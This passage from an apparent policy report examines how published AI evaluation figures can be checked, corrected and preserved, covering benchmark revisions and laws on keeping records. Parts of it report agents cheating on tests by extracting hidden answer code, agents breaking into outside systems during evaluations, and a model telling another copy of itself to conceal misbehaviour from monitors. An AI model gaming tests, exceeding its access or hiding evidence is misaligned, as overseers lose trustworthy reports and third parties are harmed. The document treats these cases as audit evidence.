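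Solozobov also compared two synthetic records of the same exchange about a billing question, both with the same successful outcome. The plain record scored 0.542. The fuller record, which added an exact model identifier, a description of the grader, a named monitor and recorded scores, scored 0.667. A release check that required the grader's identity blocked the plain record and passed the fuller one. The software can therefore distinguish between records with the same outcome, but the score was bound to rise because Solozobov added fields that the software counts. The higher score is not evidence that people can rebuild results more often from records like the fuller one.

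The lowest check score would be 0 for both records in this pair, so it would not show the improvement. A minimum is suited to deciding whether to rely on a claim, and an average can track progress between versions of a record. For someone repairing a record, the list of gaps is more useful than either. The two public records both scored 0.458, but one lacked the grader's identity and the other had gaps in its messages and tool calls.

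All this rests on a single-author preprint that used a handful of inputs, some of them synthetic, and did not carry out a replay. Solozobov chose the required evidence himself and says nobody has yet validated the choice. His plan to have two people label the required evidence independently would help. The scheme extends his earlier work, and he describes the preprints that his pilot study, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), builds on as unrefereed.

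Other scoring schemes have the same difficulty. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored published papers on five fields. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 and older kinds of benchmark 0.66. These averages depend on the choice of fields, and the researchers say they are not certain they chose the right ones. Whatever the scores, it is useful to know that no agent benchmark fully specified its test software, mainly because the papers cited a repository label, whose contents can change, rather than a fixed version.

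### Form-filling and random drills

The main objection to completeness scores is that they reward people for filling in forms. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard way to present evaluation results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, although the score measures only the documentation. A developer could raise its score by writing "staff reviewed the exclusions" in an empty field, even if nobody had reviewed them.

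Conferences on language processing introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2020. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses and found that papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Careful researchers may write better papers and also tick more boxes, but an author who knows of the pattern has an incentive to tick boxes anyway. Authors also reported more of the requested details after the checklist was introduced, so it seems to have done some good.

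A completed checklist can also miss what a reader needs. In Raff's study, success in reproducing a paper had no significant association with whether the paper had an appendix or specified its computing hardware. It was associated with whether the paper gave its settings, and most strongly with readability, which Raff measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it. Readability is hard to put on a checklist, but an outsider in a drill will soon notice if a record is hard to follow. The PCAOB similarly says that a signed-off list of audit steps should generally not be the only proof that someone performed them.

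Random drills give developers less reason to fill in forms just for show. The outside reviewer, not the developer, should randomly select the results to rebuild, and only after the developer has closed its files. AS 1215 gives auditors 14 days after a report's release to assemble the final file, and a similar deadline would stop a developer from tidying up only the records that the reviewer picks. A sentence such as "staff reviewed the exclusions" would not be enough, because the reviewer will ask who reviewed them, when, and where the notes are.

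Trying to rebuild a few safety figures from their records can reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a developer publishes 40 figures, 8 of which can't be rebuilt. A reviewer who picks five at random has a 69% chance of finding at least one of the 8, and picking ten raises that chance to 92%. Successfully rebuilding every figure in a small sample is only limited evidence that the rest can be rebuilt. Even if 17 of the 40 couldn't be, there would still be about a 5% chance that a random sample of five included none of them.

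Drills could also show which fields a score should include. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) did something similar with 22 published studies that its researchers tried to reproduce. Three problems best separated the failures from the successes: a dataset that differed from the one described, missing random seeds, and no account of how the data was split for training and testing. The ranking could easily change, because it is based on few studies and was not checked on a separate set. A developer that logged its questions over several dozen drills could build a list for its own tests and give more weight to the fields whose absence had stopped an outsider.

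An outsider can take part in only one drill per test, because after the first attempt they are no longer new to the work. Colleagues from another team are the easiest to recruit, but they share the developer's abbreviations and habits and will ask fewer questions than a stranger would. The drill checks only whether the record explains the figure, so invented transcripts that were carefully documented would pass it, as they would pass tracing and recomputation.

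## Published results that had to be rebuilt

In 2026 several organisations revised published AI test results or explained why nobody should rely on them any longer. Most of these results measure what models can do, not how often they comply with harmful requests, but the revisions concerned the same things as the 3.1%: the formula, the treatment of doubtful attempts, the grader and the tasks.

### METR's time horizons

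METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* publicly tracks models' 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which METR expects them to succeed half the time. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026. Eleven days later it corrected a mistake in the calculation, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. If it fell by the full 20%, its earlier value was about 15 hours.

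METR (2026) explains the mistake in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A model attempts each of about 230 tasks, typically eight times, and every attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to pick the h and β that best matched the results, but its software also penalised steep curves, a technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too flat.

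A small change in steepness can change the horizon a lot. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, the formula gives an h of 4^(1/β) hours, which is 4.0 hours if β is 1 and 4.7 hours if β is 0.9. The penalty lengthened the horizons of the strongest models because they pass most of the tasks and METR has few tasks long enough to show where they start to fail. It tended to shorten the horizons of weak models.

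METR explains the mistake but not how its staff noticed it. The correction needed only the pass/fail results, the task lengths and the code. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so an outsider can recompute the horizons without reading any transcripts. However, reproducing a figure from February requires the code as it stood then.

Recomputation can't recover the true lengths of the tasks. When METR (2026) released the current task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. The March analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A rough adjustment for this noise lowers the result for Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against relying on that number.

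The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on easy tasks were no longer flattening the curve. The mistake that METR fixed was therefore smaller than some of the remaining uncertainty.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

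In June 2026, METR (2026) published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from one set of runs, and said it considered none of them robust. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

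| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The treatment of doubtful runs changes this result more than twentyfold, whereas the choice of exclusion rule could roughly double the reported rate in the case of the 3.1%. The two larger values are also far above 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements unreliable above that point.

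METR's staff needed the transcripts to find the cheating, because a score file would have shown these runs as ordinary passes. METR says it usually relies on language models, keyword searches and staff to flag suspicious runs, and that several people then check those runs and settle the scores. Once each run has a label, anyone with the score file can recompute all three horizons. However, any cheating run that nobody flags is still labelled a pass.

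The runs don't show whether a model that cheated could have solved the task properly, so counting them as either failures or successes requires an assumption. Discarding them avoids that assumption, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. New runs with different instructions might help, since METR thinks prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, but they would be a new measurement.

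METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared and METR had not produced itself.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of their review. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The three figures together are more useful to an auditor than 11.3 hours alone, but an auditor would also want the list of flagged runs.

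### The first ARC-AGI-3 scores

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person:

score = min(1, h/a)²

Here *a* is the model's number of actions and *h* is the human baseline, originally the second-best result among about ten people. The paper gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the top score at launch, 0.37%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. ARC Prize's launch post of 25 March, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gave frontier AI's score as 0.26%, which matches GPT-5.4's score rather than the top one, and a reader tracing the figure would have had to guess why.

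People then submitted nearly a million scorecards from the public games. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, these showed that on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. With the second-best person as the baseline, luck could dominate the score. ARC Prize also found that a player could easily beat the baseline on nearly every level and still score below 100% because of one weak level, so it made the median person the baseline and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* dates the change to 14 April, less than three weeks after the launch.

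ARC Prize put the combined effect at a rise of about 0.5 percentage points for both people and AI, more than any of the launch scores. A new baseline can also change how models rank, even when their moves stay the same. In an invented example, model A finishes one level in 40 actions, and model B finishes a different level in 50. The second-best person needed 10 actions on each level, so A scores (10/40)² = 6.3% and B scores (10/50)² = 4.0%. The median person needed 11 actions on A's level and 20 on B's, so under the new rule A scores (11/40)² = 7.6% and B scores (20/50)² = 16%.

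Changing the baseline requires only the models' and people's action counts for each level. The ARC Prize foundation keeps much more. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how its staff went through 160 replays and reasoning traces to find out how the two models got their scores.

Outsiders can check ARC Prize's method better than its official scores. ARC Prize released 342 human replays for the 25 public games, but the official scores come from 55 unpublished games. The same update changed the versions of 15 public games, so public-game scores from March and May may reflect different game versions as well as different formulas.

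The choice of which people to count also affects the median more than the second-best result. The foundation excluded sessions in which participants rushed through the games with little effort, and an outsider would need the list of those sessions to recompute the baseline. To save money, the foundation also stopped a model once it had used five times as many actions as a person would need. Some of the stopped models might have finished the level later for a small score, but only a new run could show whether they would have.

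### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 software repair tasks, each with tests that automatically check whether a fix is correct. After the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI ran an audit to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the audit.

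OpenAI ran its model o3 on the tasks 64 times and picked out 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). About 49 had tests so narrow that they rejected many correct fixes, for instance by requiring a function name that the task never mentioned. About 26 had tests for features that the task description left out, and the other 7 had assorted faults.

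The reviewers needed the task descriptions, the tests and the original repairs, all of which were public. They used the 64 runs to choose which tasks to examine. They could not have learned why o3 failed from pass/fail results, because a run scores zero both when the model can't write the fix and when the test rejects a good fix.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with. The audit supports a lower bound of 82 faulty tasks in 500, or 16.4%. The auditors were also unlikely to find tests that accept wrong fixes, because a model passes those tasks and they were looking at failures. Similarly, an auditor who regraded only the refusals behind the 3.1% would miss errors in the responses that weren't graded as refusals.

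OpenAI published no corrected scores, and they would have been hard to calculate. Faulty tests make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some tasks or their solutions from training, which makes models look better. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a developer has kept its model's old fixes, someone could grade them again with repaired tests. That would correct the errors caused by faulty tests but not those caused by recall, because a correct fix doesn't show whether the model devised it or remembered it.

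OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found faults in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as well. Three experts had reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, but its faults still went uncorrected for 18 months.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them before it released new scores.

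The corrected set followed a month later. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch had to correct or remove 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%, which is more than the review had flagged in May.

Removing problems that a model failed raises its score even if its answers stay the same. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and none of the seven that Epoch removed, its score would go from 40% to 46.5%. For corrected problems, the records needed depend on the type of error. If only the reference answer was wrong, the model's stored answer is enough to grade the attempt again. If the question itself was wrong, the stored answer addresses a different question, so the model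 has to try again, as with the corrected tasks in *SciCode-Verified*.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Epoch calculated new scores for a selection of notable models. The other models have only their scores on the faulty set, and Epoch may be unable to rescore any that their providers have withdrawn. Epoch kept the original version available, so readers can still check which problems an old score refers to.

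Few outsiders can check most of the 135 corrections, because Epoch has published only 12 of the 338 problems to keep the others out of training data. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to a subset.

### Agents that broke into other systems

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations' systems during evaluations dating back to April. In August METR reported on an incident in which OpenAI agents taking a test had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

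Scores are little help in finding a breach, because a pass achieved with outside help looks like any other pass. Investigators need the agent's transcript and a list of what it could reach. They also need records from the organisation the agent entered, because the developer's log contains only what came back to the agent.

The disclosure came about three months after the earliest of Anthropic's affected evaluations. Anthropic's staff may have noticed the problem sooner, but nobody could have dated a breach to April without records from the time. A developer that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have known in July only that some old scores were doubtful.

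The Hugging Face incident also shows how much material an investigator may have to review. METR's account covers about 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files they exchanged. At one minute per item, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. An investigator will therefore use software to choose what to read, and may miss things for the same reason that METR may have missed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. Reading only a sample of the agents' transcripts would also be risky, because the message that explains one agent's behaviour may be in another agent's transcript.

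Investigators also cannot rely on what the agents say about themselves. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol mentions incidents at OpenAI in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR considers it reassuring that OpenAI detected incidents by monitoring its internal systems. But it warns that a later model with fewer visible incidents might only be better at avoiding detection, and that outsiders cannot rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

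### Which records were enough

All of these corrections required more than the headline figures. Detailed score files were enough for METR's March correction and the new ARC-AGI-3 baseline, but the others required the tasks, the answers or full transcripts.

| Case | Records needed | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| METR's March correction | Pass/fail results, task lengths, code | True length of most long tasks |
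| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcripts, to identify the cheating | Results without cheating |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Action counts for models and people | What models would have done after the cut-off |
| SWE-bench Verified | Task descriptions, tests, original repairs | Scores free of faulty tests and memorised solutions |
| FrontierMath | Problems and reference answers; stored answers or new runs for new scores | Corrected scores for models that Epoch did not retest |
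| Breaches by agents | Transcripts, messages between agents, access records from both sides | Anything that neither side logged |

A developer can't know in advance which kind of error it will have to correct. If METR had kept only the pass/fail results for GPT-5.6 Sol, every recomputation of the horizon would have given over 270 hours. The score file behind the 3.1% has the same limit.

The time before a correction also varied, from under three weeks for ARC-AGI-3 to 18 months for SWE-bench Verified. Records that a developer keeps only until the next release would therefore often be gone when someone needs them.

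These cases are a selected sample, and they probably make reconstruction look easier than it usually is. Every organisation here had kept enough to find the problem and chose to publish it. A developer that has lost its transcripts can't discover that its grader was wrong, and one that finds an embarrassing error may drop the figure from its next report without comment, so neither leaves a public correction to count. The cases therefore can't show how often published figures are wrong, or what share of errors could be fixed with a score file alone. The sample may also favour errors whose correction improves the developer's results. OpenAI looked for faults among tasks that its model had failed, where a fault would mean that the model was better than its score. A developer with a compliance rate of 3.1% has less reason to look among the refusals, where a fault would mean that the model is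 less safe than reported.

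## How long evidence must be kept

The developer may have deleted the transcripts used to calculate the 3.1% figure by the time someone questions it. Recent AI laws set several retention periods, but nearly all of them cover reports about tests, not the records an auditor would need to check a figure.

A retention period needs a starting event as well as a length. If a model stays on sale for more than five years, a period of ten years from release will end before a period of five years from withdrawal.

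### State laws in the US

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, these developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act's main safety and transparency requirements. They must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years".

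The clause is unclear about which model it refers to. The audit examines the whole company, so a developer that always offers some frontier model might have to keep every report indefinitely. A developer could also argue that the clause refers to the models it offered at the time of the audit, and discard the report five years after withdrawing the last of them.

The act lets developers redact trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish if they keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) contains the same clause, as does the current version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three specifies when the five years begin, though the date of publication is the natural starting point. The clause will seldom apply to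 transcripts, because a developer that publishes the 3.1% figure and leaves the transcripts out of the document has redacted nothing and so has nothing to keep under the clause.

Enforcement is also weak. The Illinois General Assembly set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but failure to keep a record is not on the list of violations. Breaking one's own frontier AI framework, the safety policy that the act requires large developers to publish, is on the list. A developer could therefore face a penalty for deleting test records only if it promised in its framework to keep them. Auditors in Illinois have a right to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, but they can't examine materials that the developer deleted before the audit.

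New York originally went further. A 2025 bill in the New York State Legislature required large developers to keep their unredacted safety protocol, with the dates of all revisions, while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* describes the same retention period for testing records under the original act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Those records had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure.

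The 2026 amendment dropped this duty. Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. The amendment replaced the original article of the law with a new one, whose only retention duty is the five-year clause on redacted information. Cooley adds that the amendment removed a yearly outside audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators had already taken the audit out of an earlier draft. Either way, New York now requires developers neither to have the audit nor to keep the test records.

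The original duty would have helped an auditor rerun the test more than rescore the replies. To let outsiders replicate the procedure behind the 3.1%, the developer would have had to keep the requests, settings and grading instructions, but arguably not the 960 replies. New York's financial regulator may write rules to implement the new law, and the state legislature invited it to consider further reporting and publication requirements. The legislature didn't mention keeping test records in that invitation.

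California has a separate law for auditors. Under the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered AI auditor must keep whatever it gave the company it audited, and any documentation necessary to demonstrate the basis of its results, for at least ten years. If an auditor rescored the 960 replies, those replies are arguably part of the basis. But Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to take copies away, in which case the auditor would have no copies to keep.

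The ten years for audit papers have no stated start either. The same law requires California's Government Operations Agency to keep complaints about an auditor for as long as the auditor stays registered, plus ten years, so the omission may be an oversight. An auditor would be wise to count from the date of the report.

AB 1405 covers only audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer such an audit in California without registering. Mondaq (2026), a legal news site, notes that California doesn't require developers to have an audit. It also reports that an executive order of 18 September brought the register's opening forward to 2027, though it gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

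### EU law

The EU's AI Act sets longer periods for high-risk systems, which include tools for certain sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Under Article 18, the provider (roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) must keep the technical documentation, its quality-management documents and the decisions of notified bodies for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service.

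The duty to keep technical documentation is the one most likely to cover transcripts. Annex IV of the act, which lists what the documentation must contain, includes "test logs" and signed, dated test reports. The act doesn't define a test log. A regulator could argue that the term means the full record of each attempt, and a provider could answer that a table of scores is enough. Keeping the transcripts is safer for the provider, since it can't recreate them if the regulator's reading prevails.

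Articles 19 and 26(6) cover a different kind of log, the events that a high-risk system records automatically while it operates. Article 19 applies to providers, and Article 26(6) to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. These logs would show what a recruitment tool did with a real applicant, but not how the developer arrived at a test score.

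The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to update their model documentation when something changes, keep earlier versions until ten years after the model went on the market, and protect the documentation from unintended alteration.

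The retention period starts when the model goes on the market, so developers don't have to keep later versions of the documentation as long. If a developer replaced a version in the ninth year, it could delete the old one a year later, even if customers still used the model. The Transparency Chapter covers facts about the model, not transcripts. A separate chapter on safety and security covers the additional documentation for the most capable models.

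| Law or code | Who keeps what | Period and starting event | Does it reach raw test transcripts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer: unredacted audit report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | No |
| Illinois SB 315, California SB 53, New York RAISE Act | Developer: information redacted from published documents | 5 years; no event named | Only if the developer published them in redacted form |
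| California AB 1405 | Auditor: reports and the documents behind the results | At least 10 years; no event named | Arguably those the auditor relied on |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Provider of a high-risk system: technical documentation and related papers | 10 years from placing on the market or into service | Possibly, as "test logs" |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer: automatic logs under their control | At least 6 months; in practice from the date of each log | No, these are logs of use |
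| EU Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter | Signatory: earlier versions of model documentation | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market | No |

### Financial audit and laboratory rules

Older fields protect working records more strongly. Under the PCAOB's AS 1215, auditors of US public companies must keep their audit files for seven years from the report's release. International auditing standards set a norm of at least five years. Once the deadline for assembling a file has passed, the auditor may add dated notes but may not remove anything.

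Laboratory rules cover the raw data itself. The FDA gives laboratories three possible periods and lets them use the shortest that applies: two years after the agency approves the product, five years after the company submits the results, or two years after the end of a study that nobody submitted. The Environmental Protection Agency's rules for pesticide studies list similar periods, plus the whole time that the company holds a permit to which the study is relevant, but require the laboratory to use the longest. The EPA's approach is a better model for AI safety figures because laboratories must keep the evidence for at least as long as the company holds the permit that depends on it.

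The FDA also makes an exception for fragile specimens, which a laboratory must keep only while they are in good enough condition to evaluate. AI test environments also decay, as websites change and old software stops running. If a laboratory closes, its records go to the archives of the company that commissioned the study, and the FDA must receive written notice. None of the three state laws has an equivalent rule for the test records of a developer that goes out of business.

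### The dates for one model

Suppose the developer ran the test behind the 3.1% in March 2028 and put the model on the market that June. An auditor reported in March 2029, and the developer withdrew the model in December 2030. The developer had signed the EU code and also sold the model as a recruitment tool, a high-risk use. The audit covered controls required by California law, and the same report served for Illinois.

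| Record | Clock starts | Earliest expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool's logs from June 2028 | June 2028 | December 2028 |
| Recruitment tool's logs from December 2030 | December 2030 | June 2031 |
| Information redacted from the release report | June 2028, on publication | June 2033 |
| Unredacted audit report, Illinois | December 2030, on withdrawal | December 2035 |
| Technical documentation of the recruitment tool | June 2028 | June 2038 |
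| Earlier versions of the model documentation, EU code | June 2028 | June 2038 |
| Auditor's report and supporting documents, California | March 2029 | March 2039 |

The Illinois date is based on reading the clause as referring to this model. If it refers to any frontier model the company offers, the period doesn't begin to run out while the company still offers a successor.

The first row shows the problem with the six-month minimum. If the auditor begins work on 1 March 2029 and the provider has deleted each log after six months, the oldest surviving log dates from 1 September 2028. The auditor can't see anything the tool did in June, July or August, its first three months on the market. If an early fault made the tool reject applicants with foreign degrees, and the developer quietly fixed it in August, the surviving logs would contain no sign of it.

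A provider that expects a yearly audit would have trouble defending six months as a retention period appropriate to the system's purpose. A log can be almost a year old when the auditor first looks at it, and the audit then takes several months. Eighteen months would be a more sensible minimum.

The table has no row for the test transcripts. Unless they count as test logs for the recruitment tool, the developer could have deleted them in April 2028, eleven months before the audit report, without breaking any of these rules. Under New York's original act, the developer would have had to keep its test records until December 2035.

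The older rules would also give different dates. The PCAOB's seven years, counted from the audit report, would end in March 2036. If the release in June 2028 counted as approval, the FDA's shortest period would end in June 2030, while the model was still on sale. Under the pesticide rules, the laboratory would have to keep the records until at least mid-2033, five years after submission, because that date is later than the model's withdrawal.

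### Periods based on purpose

Since the legal periods vary so much, a developer needs some other way to decide how long to keep its test evidence. The evidence should last as long as people rely on the claim, with extra time for errors to come to light, and it should not disappear while someone can still bring a legal claim. As a formula,

expiry = the later of (R + D) and L,

where R is the date when people stop relying on the claim, D is the time allowed for errors to surface, and L is the last date for legal action.

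People often keep relying on a measurement after the model is withdrawn. Suppose that in 2030 the developer cites the 3.1% as the baseline for a successor and reports that the successor's rate is a third lower. Anyone who relies on that comparison also relies on the old figure. R is then the date when the developer withdraws the successor, unless it has measured a new baseline by then.

It is harder to decide how long to keep evidence for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. The Illinois General Assembly defines deploying as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying. When the developer takes down its download page, it arguably stops deploying the model, but people may rely on the published compliance rate for years afterwards. R then has no clear date, and the developer should keep at least the small files permanently.

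Five years is a cautious choice for D. The slowest correction described earlier took 18 months, but other errors may take longer to surface. Five years also matches both the Illinois law and New York's original act.

L depends on the country and the type of claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It generally ends a company's liability ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if a personal injury was slow to appear. It also gives companies a reason to keep evidence, because if a defendant fails to produce relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume the product defective unless the defendant can rebut this.

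In the example, if reliance ended with the withdrawal in December 2030, R + D is December 2035. L is later, in June 2038, so the developer should keep the evidence until then. If the 3.1% figure remained the baseline for a successor that the developer withdrew in December 2034, R + D would be December 2039, and the developer should keep the evidence until that date, 18 months longer.

The case for keeping evidence for 25 years is weaker. Storing the manifest and the scores that long costs almost nothing, but few physical injuries from a chatbot will take decades to appear, and keeping old transcripts has its own risks.

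### Different periods for different artifacts

Artifacts differ in size, in how quickly they become unusable, and in how much harm a leak could cause. The following periods are a proposal based on the formula, and no law sets them.

| Artifact | Rough size | Proposed period | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest, protocol, scores, calculation code, approvals | A few megabytes | Life of the company, then transfer to an archive | No expiry |
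| Transcripts and error logs | About 15 MB for 960 long replies; hundreds of gigabytes for a large agent test | The full period from the formula | June 2038 |
| Raw grader outputs and human checks | A few megabytes | As long as the transcripts | June 2038 |
| Test environment, in working order | Gigabytes to terabytes | Two years after reliance ends | December 2032 |
| Tested checkpoint and its filters | About 2 TB for a trillion parameters | Five years after reliance ends, with a working setup for the first two | December 2035 |

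The developer should keep the manifest longest because it identifies everything else. If the developer deletes the transcripts in 2038 and an auditor finds another copy in its archive in 2040, only the manifest can show that the copy is the right file.

A token is about four characters of English, so a reply at the 4,000-token limit takes up about 16 kilobytes, and 960 such replies take up about 15 megabytes. Agent transcripts can be much longer. The larger budget in the AISI hacking tests described earlier was 100 million tokens per run. At that budget, one run could produce 400 megabytes of text, and 1,000 runs could produce 400 gigabytes, which still fits on an ordinary hard drive.

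Grader outputs should be kept as long as the transcripts because the grader may be impossible to run again. Developers sometimes use another company's model as the grader, and they can't preserve its weights. If that company retires the model in 2029, an auditor who wants to know why it marked a half-finished recipe as a refusal will have only the stored output. The 100 human checks in the manifest are also worth keeping, since an auditor could use them to test how closely a replacement grader matches human judgement.

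A checkpoint with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter takes two bytes. At an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte per month, one copy costs $480 a year, and three copies from June 2028 to December 2035 cost $10,800. That is about 1% of the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderate-level audit. The files that a developer would need to resume training are several times larger, but rerunning a test doesn't require them. A developer needs to keep only the checkpoints that produced a published figure or supported a decision.

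### Why saved weights are not enough

To get a reply from a file of weights, an engineer needs the code that defines how the model uses them, the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens and back), the model's prompt format, and software to run it all. Large models usually also need kernels written for a particular generation of GPUs, and weights stored in an unusual number format may need hardware that supports it.

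By 2035 the original GPUs may have worn out, and new ones may not run the old kernels. Engineers could then adapt the model to new software, but this would change the rounding, and a small mistake could change the model's behaviour. If the adapted model complied with 6% of the requests, the auditor wouldn't know whether the developer had misreported the 3.1% or the engineers had made a mistake.

When a developer runs the original test, it could prepare for a later move to new hardware by saving the model's scores for the possible next tokens on about 50 prompts, together with the replies. After the move, engineers would feed the same prompts and replies through the model and compare the new scores with the saved ones, much as Karvonen and colleagues check stored replies against a model. They could also run this check once a year while the original machines still work. A failed check might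 lead someone to find a missing software package while the people who built the system still remember it.

The 3.1% figure is a claim about the product, so the developer must also keep the input filter. Without the filter, an auditor could rerun the test only on the unfiltered model.

### Commitments to preserve retired models

Some developers intend to keep old models anyway. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily internally from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a less formal statement about one model. When OpenAI retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, he wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive for historians.

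Anthropic made its promise mainly for reasons other than checking old safety figures. Some of its models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users were attached to older models, and researchers may want to study those models. Anthropic also cited uncertainty about whether models have welfare that matters morally.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of released models for "the lifetime of the company" would still be useful to an auditor, since the weights would be kept after a model's withdrawal. However, it doesn't extend to every checkpoint, so an auditor might find the released model in the archive but not the one that was tested. It also doesn't cover the scaffolds, filters and serving software used in each test. The company's lifetime may be short in a young industry, and nobody outside Anthropic can enforce the promise. A developer that wants its archive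 to serve auditors should add the tested checkpoints and arrange for someone to take over the files if the company closes.

### The case for deletion

Storing records also carries risk, and developers have legitimate reasons to delete them, including privacy law. Developers may build test requests from real conversations, so one of the 1,000 requests could contain a customer's name and medical history. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires, and gives people a right to ask for erasure. It makes exceptions for legal duties and legal claims, but a ten-year period that a developer chose for itself is not a legal duty, so the developer would have to justify it on other grounds.

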